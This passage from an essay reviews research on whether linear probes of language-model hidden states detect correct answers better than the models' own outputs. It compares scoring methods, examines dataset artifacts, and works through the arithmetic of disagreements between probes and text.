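The probe beat the output in all six comparisons when it was applied at the exact answer, but lost two of them when it was applied at the end of the reply. Researchers who tested only the end of the reply might have concluded that the output was the better guide. The probe's advantage also varies by task. It is very large on Winobias, where the output's scores are close to chance, and small for Llama on TriviaQA.

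These figures are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than a high $K$, because they come from comparing answers to different questions. A probe can do well by detecting which questions are hard, without any information about which answer is right. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question scored 0.76 before the model had written anything. Gekhman and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by comparing only answers to the same question.

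Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model usually answered wrongly or gave many different answers, but hardly changed where the model was already mostly right. On many questions, therefore, the model sometimes wrote a correct answer, and the probe could pick it out even though the model did not write it more often than other answers.

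Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but seldom better than a score based on output probabilities alone. The exceptions were mainly between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truth in several separate ways instead of one, but the pattern would also arise if each probe partly learned cues peculiar to its dataset. Under either explanation, good results on trivia don't justify trusting the same probe on a legal argument.

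### Causal and logical questions

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) extends the view from recalling facts to reasoning. It uses yes-or-no questions about short invented stories. The right answer follows the story even when the story contradicts common sense, as in one where smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe only on stories that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 that contradict it. The test is demanding because a probe that had only learned common sense would get nearly all 80 wrong.

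The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Ding and Zhang took the models' own answers from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". These answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time, and larger models did no better. A control probe trained on randomly shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower than the real one, so the real probe's accuracy wasn't just the result of being flexible enough to fit any labels.

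Ding and Zhang also tested whether the model uses the information. For 30 questions, they compared Qwen2.5 7B's next-token probabilities for the original question with those for a version with cause and effect swapped. They then removed the hidden-state direction that separates such pairs. This shrank the difference between the two sets of probabilities by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. The result partly answers the worry that a probe may find a feature the model ignores. But shifting the hidden state along that direction didn't reliably change the model's yes-or-no answers.

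The same knowledge appeared in the output when Ding and Zhang changed the question's format. Qwen2.5 7B answered 26.3% of the questions correctly when it had to say yes or no, but 98.8% when it chose between options A and B, each of which gave one direction of cause and effect. The language-model head produces both answers. This knowledge therefore isn't hidden by Gekhman and colleagues' definition, because an external score can recover it even though the yes-or-no format doesn't bring it out.

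Another problem is that the labels for the 80 questions are partly confounded with question format. Ding and Zhang acknowledge this, so they rest their claim about what the probe reads on a more tightly controlled set of stories. On that set, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B and the model's written answers were both right every time, so the result supports the probe but shows no disagreement between the two. In one variant, which withheld two types of story from the probe's training, the probe got only 8.3% of one type right, while the model's answers were all correct.

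Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed logically. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964.

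The problems came from 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training. Wording alone was a much weaker predictor of validity. A score based on word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached 0.759, and a classifier on a separate text encoder reached 0.642. When the invalid conclusion used essentially the same words as the valid one in a different order, the probe still scored 0.897. So the network had computed something about validity that its answers did not show.

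Most of that information nevertheless reached the output. The model writes "YES" whenever the "YES" logit is higher than the "NO" logit. The difference between the two logits was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887 when used as a score. But the difference typically lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the invalid conclusions got a "YES".

Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues fitted the new threshold on other logical structures, without using hidden states. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave an accuracy of 82%, mainly because the examples shifted the logit differences back towards zero. In a wider comparison of five models and 90 combinations of wording and answer labels, accuracy fell as the distance from the threshold grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

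The probe's advantage also shrank as models got larger. For Qwen3 8B, the probe scored 0.989 and the logit difference 0.980. When that model wrote freely, it was right only 84.8% of the time, partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Applying a fitted threshold to the logit difference gave 94.2% accuracy.

The probe on hidden states had a larger advantage on a second task, which asked where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. For paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.70 and the logit difference scored 0.59. This fits the view better than the logic result does, because moving a threshold can't improve a ranking. But 0.70 is a weak signal, and on longer paths both readouts were close to chance.

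### What the inference needs

These experiments support the limited claim that a model's usual way of answering can fail to use information the network has computed. The failures have different causes. A badly placed threshold makes a model answer "YES" to everything, an awkward format makes it fall back on common sense, and a correct name may have too low a probability to appear in 1,000 samples. To conclude that the classifier has access to knowledge the output lacks, researchers need a fair external comparison and a probe that hasn't learned the task itself.

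Hidden knowledge is hard to establish because, by definition, an internal score must beat every possible external score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores and trained none of them, whereas they trained their probe on about 2,000 labelled questions. Guo and colleagues also found that P(True) depends heavily on how researchers compute it. A better external score could therefore narrow the 40% gap, perhaps to nothing for Llama. The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) includes the answer "Mostly Not".

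The second requirement is that the answer come from the language model and not from the probe's training. A probe with enough capacity and labels could learn to compute the answer from whatever the hidden state records about the question. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can only weigh and add the numbers in the hidden state. Testing on new facts or new logical structures reduces it further, since the probe can't have memorised them.

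But a simple probe can still learn something other than what it is meant to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy, a result explained entirely by differences in how the tasks were laid out.

Klein (2026) shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that accuracy can't reveal such a mistake. He trained probes to detect whether restaurant reviews praised the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. He tested them on reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed. In Qwen2.5 7B, this moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average distance between the scores for good and bad service, depending on the probe, although the probes were about equally accurate. The effect was much smaller when he trained probes on reviews in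 which the two opinions were unrelated. A truth probe can go wrong in the same way if, for example, the true statements in its training data tend to be more familiar than the false ones.

One remedy is to train on pairs that differ in only one respect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes trained on two versions of the same multi-step problem, identical except that one contains a wrong intermediate answer. The probe then can't use the question's topic or wording to tell the two apart.

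A probe's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy when the text is wrong, which is the case that matters here. A good model's text is usually right, so a probe can score well by agreeing with it. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a direct test in which models judged whether worked solutions used valid reasoning. A probe trained on cases that the model judged correctly reached 89% accuracy on new cases of the same kind, but fell below chance on flawed solutions that the model had judged valid. Adding such solutions to the training data raised its accuracy on them only to about chance.

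In the cases where the model was fooled, the probe's estimate that the reasoning was valid rose from near 50% to above 80% as the model reasoned towards its verdict. The flawed solutions had correct final answers, and the hidden states came to reflect the correctness of the answer instead of the validity of the reasoning. Both the text and the hidden states were wrong, so a probe could not have recovered a better judgement.

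The signal can also disappear on longer problems. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe on Qwen3.5 9B had an AUROC of 0.98 on reworded problems of length 16, 0.75 at length 64 and 0.54 at length 256. At the layer tested, the probe did little better than guessing on the longest problems, though the answer might still be encoded elsewhere in the network.

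## The view that the classifier adds little to the output

Sceptics argue that careful use of the model's output can recover most of the information a classifier extracts from the hidden states. They accept that such classifiers often outperform the model's written answers, but object that researchers tend to compare a classifier trained on labelled examples with a crude, untrained score from the output, and then attribute the whole difference to the hidden states.

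### Two ways to score the same answer

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between hidden states and output in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its internal readout uses a direction, the average difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong answers in 50 labelled examples. The readout scores each answer by how closely its hidden state aligns with this direction, then picks the answer with the highest score.

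On two multiple-choice benchmarks of factual knowledge, the direction beat the output by up to 32 percentage points. But this comparison used *cloze scoring* for the output. A sceptic would ask how the direction compares with *lettered answers*, the other common method, because a lead over cloze scoring alone doesn't show that the hidden states contain anything the output lacks.

Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?" and the options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. In cloze scoring, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) defines it, the prompt contains the question but not the options. A program computes the probability that the model would continue with the text of each option and picks the most probable option.

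A model might give a probability of 0.50 to "CO2", 0.20 to "carbon dioxide" and 0.25 to "oxygen". If the test lists "carbon dioxide" and "oxygen" as options but not "CO2", cloze scoring picks "oxygen", although the model puts 70% of its probability on the right gas. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes this problem, in which several correct wordings compete for probability but the test lists only one.

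In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all four options with the letters A to D, and the program compares only the probabilities of the letters. The model no longer has to divide its probability between "CO2" and "carbon dioxide", since "B" stands for both. It can also compare the options before it answers. The 4-billion-parameter model that Sood and Savelka trained to write letters scored 26 points higher with this method than when it was scored by the probabilities of the full answers.

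Cloze scoring also penalises long answers. It favours common phrases too, since it mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language, a fault that *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out. Researchers have two common corrections for an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$s_{\text{length}} = \frac{\log P(a \mid q)}{\text{number of characters in } a} \qquad s_{\text{prior}} = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a)$$

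The second correction compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability without the question. If the question raises the probability of "oxygen" from 0.05 to 0.25 and that of "carbon dioxide" from 0.01 to 0.20, it makes "oxygen" 5 times as likely and "carbon dioxide" 20 times as likely. The corrected score is therefore higher for "carbon dioxide", the right answer, although the model and its hidden states are unchanged.

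A lettered baseline would have the advantage of a prompt that lists all the options, which has little to do with readouts. Armstrong and colleagues score each candidate from a prompt that contains only the question and that candidate, so the hidden state can't reflect a comparison with the other options. If lettered answers beat the direction, part of their lead could come from this difference in prompts. It would be fairer to compare lettered answers with a probe on the hidden states that follow the lettered prompt.

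Cloze scoring is sometimes a stronger baseline than lettered scoring. *OLMES* (2024) notes that it can get much better performance out of models for which the lettered format is unnatural. The two methods can also give opposite results on whether a model has improved. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested small chat models before and after compressing their weights to 4 bits. On 2,000 questions, one model with 1.7 billion parameters gained 9.8 points by a length-adjusted cloze score but lost 13.6 points by lettered answers. Compression had changed which answer positions the models tended to choose, which affects lettered scores. A fair comparison therefore requires trying several output scores and using the one that works best for the model being tested.

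### When the wording gives the answer away

The direction had its largest lead over cloze scoring, 38 to 52 points, on a third benchmark, TruthfulQA. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, often because of a popular misconception. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of the question of which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", but the correct response is that no answer is objectively correct.

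Someone who had never seen the razor question could still guess that the cautious sentence was the right option and the brand name the wrong one. A classifier trained on such examples can learn to label cautious wording as correct, in which case its success would be weak evidence that the model encodes the right answers. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction fitted to factual questions failed on TruthfulQA, and they conclude that models represent the two kinds of correctness separately. The failure could also mean that each direction partly detects cues specific to its dataset, as could also be true of Orgad and colleagues' probes.

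Researchers could check for such cues by having the classifier score the answers without their questions. A classifier that did well wouldn't necessarily be relying on style, because some answers can be judged true or false on their own. For example, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) quotes a TruthfulQA option that names Nauru as the smallest country of at least one square mile.

Other datasets have more obvious cues. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets used to test detectors of false answers. Four put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. A score based only on word similarity between the answers, with no access to a language model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four, and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Hidden states record the wording of the prompt, so a probe can exploit the same cues. Methods that did so scored 0.85 to 1.00 on these datasets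 and fell to nearly chance when Hussain and Kantarcioglu removed the cues.

A probe can also look accurate because the false statements are absurd. An influential early dataset made false sentences by replacing the last part of true ones at random, for instance changing the 1 in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" to 34. It also includes "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis et al., 2025) repeats the original experiment with the same probe, a small neural network called SAPLMA, and then makes the task more realistic in two steps.

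First, they chose false statements that were plausible under the model. They filled each sentence template with every available alternative and measured how likely each result was under the model. They kept facts whose true version ranked in the most likely tenth, and drew the falsehood from alternatives that were at most slightly less likely than the truth.

Second, they used the model's own answers. They asked it each trivia question ten times and kept the questions it got right about half the time, which gave them both true and false answers.

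For Llama 2 7B, accuracy at the best layer was 83% on the original statements, 74% to 77% on the plausible falsehoods, and 59% on the model's own answers. For OPT 6.7B, an older model, the best figures were 71%, 65% and 58%. Guessing would get about 50%. The probe kept most of its advantage over guessing on the plausible falsehoods but lost most of it on the model's own answers.

The last test may understate what probes can do, because Servedio and colleagues kept questions that the model answers inconsistently. SAPLMA also reads the last token of the text, and Orgad and colleagues got much better results from the token that contains the answer. Both models are several generations old, too. But a detector of false answers has to work on text that the model wrote, and 83% accuracy on statements about things like flying zebras is a poor predictor of its accuracy on that text.

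The original study's output baselines also barely worked, which makes the probe's 27-point lead over them less impressive. Asking a model to label each sentence true or false after a few examples gave an average accuracy of 54%, and Servedio and colleagues got nearly the same figure when they repeated the test. Comparing the model's responses to "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?" gave 56%.

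### Adding hidden states to everything else

A fairer test gives both sides the same labels and training. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) did this by building the strongest detector they could without hidden states, then adding hidden states and measuring the improvement.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks, and trained detectors to predict which responses were wrong. In open recall, the model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue number. A response counts as an error if it contains a number that doesn't exist. In the other task, the model answers multiple-choice questions.

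The output baseline, $S^*$, combines five kinds of information:

- the answer itself, such as the letter or catalogue number
- its form, such as its length
- its text
- token probabilities and the agreement among several sampled responses, plus stated confidence in open recall
- the prompt

A separate classifier turns each kind into a score, and a second-stage classifier learns how to weigh the five scores. To test the hidden states $H$, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe at about 70% of the model's depth and gave its score to the second stage as a sixth input. The gain is

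$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The first row shows why a probe's own score is a poor measure of its value. The probe has an AUROC of 0.94, but adding it to the output baseline improves the ranking of only 16 in every 10,000 pairs of one wrong and one right response.

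The largest gain, Llama's, shrank when Li and colleagues gave the baseline more text. The baseline had used only the text of the chosen option, but Llama usually explained its choice, in a reply with a median length of 886 characters. With the full reply added, the baseline rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689 and the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. About a third of Llama's apparent gain from the hidden states was therefore available in its written reply. Qwen usually wrote just one letter, so its gain hardly changed.

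Weakening the baseline had the opposite effect. Without token probabilities and repeated samples, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell from 0.82 to 0.57, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. For Llama, the gain became 0.222. But Qwen's complete detector got worse, falling from 0.849 to 0.825, so reporting only the gain would have made the worse detector look about nine times as successful.

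Open recall has its own weakness as a test, because the same made-up catalogue numbers can occur in both the training and the test data, so a classifier may memorise which ones are false. The catalogue number alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. Li and colleagues also tried a variant that divided the catalogue numbers into five groups and tested on one group at a time. The baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285. They caution that this variant changes the task, and that they have no valid estimate for numbers the detector has never seen. Still, the gains on open recall were probably tiny partly because the original task was easy for the baseline.

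Features of the question alone can provide a strong baseline for predicting whether a model will answer correctly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3 1.7B and trained probes on the last hidden state before the answer. The competing classifiers used only the question's words, length, subject and similar features, including a rough difficulty category from the dataset. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 points better than the best of these classifiers on all questions, and 3.0 points better on questions about facts from before the model's training data ended. On obscure facts from that period, it did 2.5 points worse. All three differences are within the variation between test folds. The baseline didn't include the model's confidence in its answer, which would probably have narrowed the differences further.

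Larger gains can shrink in the same way. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a model with 2.6 billion parameters while it worked on logic puzzles. The probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning in responses that had not yet stated an answer. Adding its score to token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.243 on one set of puzzles and by 0.153 on a second, harder set. On the second set, Kirin then added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as the length of the proof it needed. The gain from the probe's score fell to 0.053, with a margin of error that just included zero. This baseline was generous because one of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new puzzle.

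Much of the probe's information was also visible in the text. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong response to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases in the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time.

### What a small gain is worth

Defenders of probes can answer that an AUROC gain should be judged against the room for improvement. Qwen's baseline on open recall was 0.9889, so a perfect detector would have gained only 0.0111. Adding the hidden states achieved about 14% of that. By the same calculation, it achieved 14% of the possible gain for Llama on open recall, 16% for Qwen on multiple choice, and 17% for Llama on multiple choice with its full reply in the baseline. By this measure, the hidden states helped about equally on the two tasks, and the raw gains differ mainly because the baselines differ. All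 four gains are larger than their margins of error.

Some models also show much larger gains. With Llama 3.2 3B, Kazei found that the probe beat question features by 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3 1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained only 6 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests that the likely cause is Llama's training, which included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong. A result of 3 points on one small model therefore doesn't justify a general claim about probes. But these larger gains are again measured against question features alone, so they don't show how much the probe would add to Llama's output.

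Probes also worked on a dataset that passed one of the tests used to identify the faulty ones. On HaluBench, where the word-similarity score was no better than chance, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that two trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.91, while methods that used no labels stayed near chance. These untrained methods are a weak comparison, so the result is stronger evidence that the hidden states contain a useful signal than that the output lacks it. On another dataset, RAGTruth, none of the 22 methods they tested did significantly better than guessing.

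A strong output baseline may also be impractical. Lettered scoring needs a list of options, which open questions don't have. Li and colleagues' baseline uses six sampled responses to each multiple-choice question. One popular method that checks responses for consistency requires ten extra runs of the model per prompt, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, whereas the SAPLMA probe adds about a tenth of a second once the hidden states are available. A company that answers millions of questions might accept a slightly worse detector to avoid the extra runs. This argument applies only to those who run the model themselves, since a customer who receives only text can't read the hidden states.

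The probe's value also depends on when it is used. Kirin's probe gives its estimate 48 tokens into the reasoning, before there are any finished answers to compare. Once several responses to the same question were complete, Kirin found that the probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used their agreement to decide which questions to leave unanswered. An early estimate could still save the compute needed to produce those responses.

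Finally, the test that makes hidden states look redundant can be run in reverse, by adding the output to the hidden states. On multiple choice, this raised Li and colleagues' AUROC by 0.020 for Qwen and 0.015 for Llama, less than the gain from adding the hidden states to the output. On open recall, it raised AUROC by 0.047 and 0.060, many times the gain from adding the hidden states. If a small gain proves that a readout is dispensable, then the output is dispensable on multiple choice and the hidden states are dispensable on open recall.

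## The view that each is a partial readout

In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the output and the hidden states each added information to the other, which is consistent with each readout capturing only part of what the model has computed. Liu and colleagues proposed this view in 2023, after comparing a model's text with a probe question by question. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021 that are far weaker than current ones, so their percentages are mainly of historical interest, but their way of sorting disagreements is still useful.

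Suppose that a model's text is right on 70% of questions and a probe on 75%. The 5-point gap is only a net difference. The probe might be right where the text is wrong on 15% of the questions, and the text right where the probe is wrong on 10%. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model computes the right answer but writes a wrong one on 5% of questions. Stephen Casper used similar figures to describe that reading, before arguing against it, in a talk presenting the work of Liu and colleagues.

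### Three kinds of disagreement

For each question, Liu and colleagues compared the probability that each readout gave to the correct answer. The text's probability came from the model's token probabilities for two possible answers, such as "true" and "false". The probe was linear and read the last layer. They defined three kinds of disagreement:

- *Confabulation*: the text is confidently wrong, and the probe is unsure.
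- *Heterogeneity*: the text and the probe do well on different questions, so that one is often confidently right where the other is unsure.
- *"Deception"*: both are confident, the probe is right and the text is wrong.

Suppose a model is asked whether Sting is a police officer, and the correct answer is "no". With invented numbers, the case is confabulation if the probability of "no" is 5% according to the text and 55% according to the probe. It fits heterogeneity if those probabilities are 45% and 95%, and it is "deception" if they are 5% and 95%. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because the label describes only the probabilities and doesn't imply an intention to mislead.

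If probes did better mainly because models compute truths they don't write, most disagreements should be "deception". Liu and colleagues tested this on three datasets. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine, SciQ has science exam questions (here with one right and one wrong option), and CREAK has true and false statements written by crowdworkers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

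| Dataset and model | Text | Probe | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate in all six comparisons. But on BoolQ and SciQ, the text was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. In most disagreements, at least one readout had low confidence.

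Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", but it also had many in which the probe was wrong, and the text's accuracy was close to chance. A readout that is confident but no better than chance will often confidently contradict a good probe, even if its only fault is a bias towards one answer. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and think better prompts would probably change the results, especially on CREAK. These cases are therefore weak evidence that the models had computed answers they couldn't express.

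Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's advantage to calibration. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas its text was reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two. Poor calibration can lower accuracy on two-way questions. If a model assigns "true" a probability of 60% when the evidence supports only 45%, it answers "true" even though "false" is more likely.

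The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of each task and the language model was not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its text beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. The probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Casper added that in unpublished experiments, the fine-tuned model's text also did better than probes trained for consistency instead of on labels.

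More recent results also suggest that the calibration advantage comes largely from training. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares two probes with several confidence scores taken from a model's output. Before any adjustment, a probe had the lowest calibration error. After Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a sigmoid that converts raw scores into probabilities, the output scores generally had lower calibration error than the probes. A linear probe still had the best Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Unlike calibration error, the Brier score also depends on how well a readout separates right answers from wrong ones.

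### Who is right when they differ

On a question with only two possible answers, a disagreement means that exactly one readout is right. This makes it possible to work out how often the classifier is the right one. Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $b$ the text's accuracy and $d$ the share of questions on which they disagree. Let $x$ be the share on which only the classifier is right, and $y$ the share on which only the text is right. Then

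$$x + y = d \qquad \text{and} \qquad x - y = a - b$$

The second equation holds because questions that both get right count equally towards $a$ and $b$, and so cancel out. Adding the equations and dividing by $2d$ gives the classifier's share of correct answers among the disagreements:

$$\frac{x}{d} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2d}$$

For GPT-J on SciQ, $a$ is 0.886 and $b$ is 0.841. Liu and colleagues don't report $d$. If $d$ was 0.15, the classifier was right in $0.5 + 0.045/0.30$, or 65%, of the disagreements. On BoolQ the accuracies are 0.625 and 0.618, and if $d$ was 0.20, the classifier was right in only 52% of the disagreements, little better than chance.

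For a given accuracy gap, the classifier is right in a smaller share of disagreements when disagreements are more common. A gap of 4.5 percentage points is nearly half the disagreement rate if the classifier and the text disagree on 10% of cases, but less than a fifth if they disagree on 25%.

The published figures also limit $d$ on SciQ. The error rates of 11.4% and 15.9% add up to 27.3%, so $d$ can't be higher than that. A weighted average of two readouts can't choose an answer that both rank below another, so it is right only if at least one of them is right. At least one is right on a share $(a+b+d)/2$ of questions. The weighted combination's accuracy was 90.5%, so $d$ must be at least 8.3%. Across this range, the classifier is right in 58% to 77% of the disagreements.

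A narrower estimate requires knowing how far the errors of the two readouts overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two readouts have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both are wrong on a share

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues studied pairs of different models that judged the same false claims. With one common type of probe, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.28. If the errors of GPT-J's two readouts had the same correlation, its error rates on SciQ would imply that both readouts are wrong on 5% of questions and that they disagree on 17%. The classifier would be right in 63% of those disagreements. This estimate is rough because two readouts of the same model may share more errors than readouts of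 two different models.

Shared errors also limit how many mistakes disagreement can reveal. With $d$ at 0.15, the SciQ probe makes 114 mistakes per 1,000 questions, and the text contradicts it on about 53 of them. On the other 61, both give the same wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar limit for probes on two different models, where disagreement exposed on average 39% to 43% of the better probe's mistakes.

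Agreement between the readouts is therefore stronger evidence when the readouts are more accurate. Under the same assumptions, an answer both readouts agree on is right 93% of the time on SciQ but only 65% of the time on BoolQ.

The rule stops working when both readouts can be wrong in different ways, as with questions that have many possible answers. Let $z$ be the share of all questions on which the readouts differ and both are wrong. The classifier's share of correct answers among the disagreements is then

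$$\frac{x}{d} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b-z}{2d}$$

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) gives a real example, although it compares a classifier with a lookup table, not with generated text. The task is to label the emphasis on words, and the table gives each word its most common label in the training data. On the words where a classifier on Qwen3.8 27B disagreed with the table, the classifier was right 51.4% of the time, the table 30.8%, and neither 17.8%. The two-way rule would have given 60% for the classifier.

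When the same model labeled words using a prompt with 500 examples, it was right on 39.5% of the words where its label differed from the table's, and the table was right on 39.8%. Always choosing either one would mislabel most of these words.

### Combining the classifier and the text

Even on two-way questions, the rule gives only an average over all disagreements. At 65%, the classifier is wrong in about one disagreement in three, and average accuracy can't show which ones. Each readout's confidence on the particular question can help identify them.

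Suppose the classifier and the text disagree on 150 of 1,000 SciQ questions, and the classifier is right on 97 of those 150. Suppose also that the classifier is more confident on 90 of the 150 and right on 77 of those, while the text is more confident on the other 60 and right on 40. Always following the classifier gives the right answer on 97 of the disagreements, but following whichever readout is more confident gives the right answer on 117, or 78%.

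Liu and colleagues made use of confidence by averaging the two probabilities for each answer:

$$p_{\text{combined}} = \lambda\, p_{\text{probe}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{text}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ separately for each dataset, using 500 labelled examples. Suppose the probe has weight $\lambda = 0.6$. If the probe gives the right answer 45% and the text gives it 90%, the weighted average is 63%, so the text corrects the probe. If the probe gives 95% and the text 30%, the average is 69%, and the probe corrects the text. But if the probe gives 60% and an overconfident text gives 5%, the average is 38%, which is wrong even though the probe was right. Averaging therefore works best when both readouts are reasonably calibrated.

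This may be why the combination helped most on SciQ, the dataset on which the text was best calibrated. For GPT-J, the combination reached 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the text. If the readouts disagreed on 15% of questions, the combination would have been right in 78% of those cases, compared with 65% for the probe. On BoolQ and CREAK, it gained at most 0.3 points over the probe. Liu and colleagues say the SciQ improvement is nearly as large as the probe's lead over the text, but their figures don't support this. The combination gained 1.9 points over the probe for GPT-J and 0.9 for GPT-2 XL, while the probe led the text by 4.5 and 2.7.

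Newer models show the same pattern of complementary errors and small gains. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, trained detectors to predict whether Qwen3.5 9B had answered factual questions correctly. The detectors used hidden states, token probabilities, attention patterns, or measures of how much each layer's components contributed to the answer. The hidden-state detector was best by a wide margin, but each of the others was right in a third to a half of the cases where the hidden-state detector was wrong.

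Combining the signals nevertheless raised AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021 over the hidden states alone. A weaker detector that corrects half of a stronger one's mistakes is also wrong on some cases the stronger one got right. The combined system improves only if it relies on the weaker detector in the right cases, and confidence only partly indicates which cases those are.

Liu, Tang and Tung examined this in one of their combined detectors by replacing its token-probability inputs with average values and checking which verdicts changed. For questions the model answered from memory, 3.9% of verdicts changed, and the original verdict was right in 75% of those cases. With Gemma 4, the original was right in 71% of the 1.4% that changed. Token probabilities helped less when the prompt included a relevant passage, where the original verdicts were right in only 58% and 60% of the changed cases. The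 weaker signals mostly changed verdicts when the rest of the detector was nearly undecided.

Which readout is best can also depend on the dataset. One output-based method draws ten extra answers to a question and measures how well they agree. On TriviaQA questions that Qwen answered from memory, this method had an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.859 for the hidden-state detector. On PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, the hidden-state detector did better, with 0.917 compared with 0.884. Qwen answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 22% of the PopQA questions. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, agreement among samples is not a good sign that the answer is correct.

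### Two routes within one probe

Liu and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from different "prediction pathways", meaning that the probe and the text use partly different information. Even a single probe can draw on more than one source. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect false answers in 12 models on four sets of factual questions.

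Luo and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", so that later tokens couldn't draw on them. This changed some of the probe's verdicts. They call those cases question-anchored and the rest answer-anchored. The two groups respond differently to blocking by definition, so the researchers also ran a separate test in which the model processed its answer without any question. The probe's estimates shifted substantially in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the answer-anchored ones.

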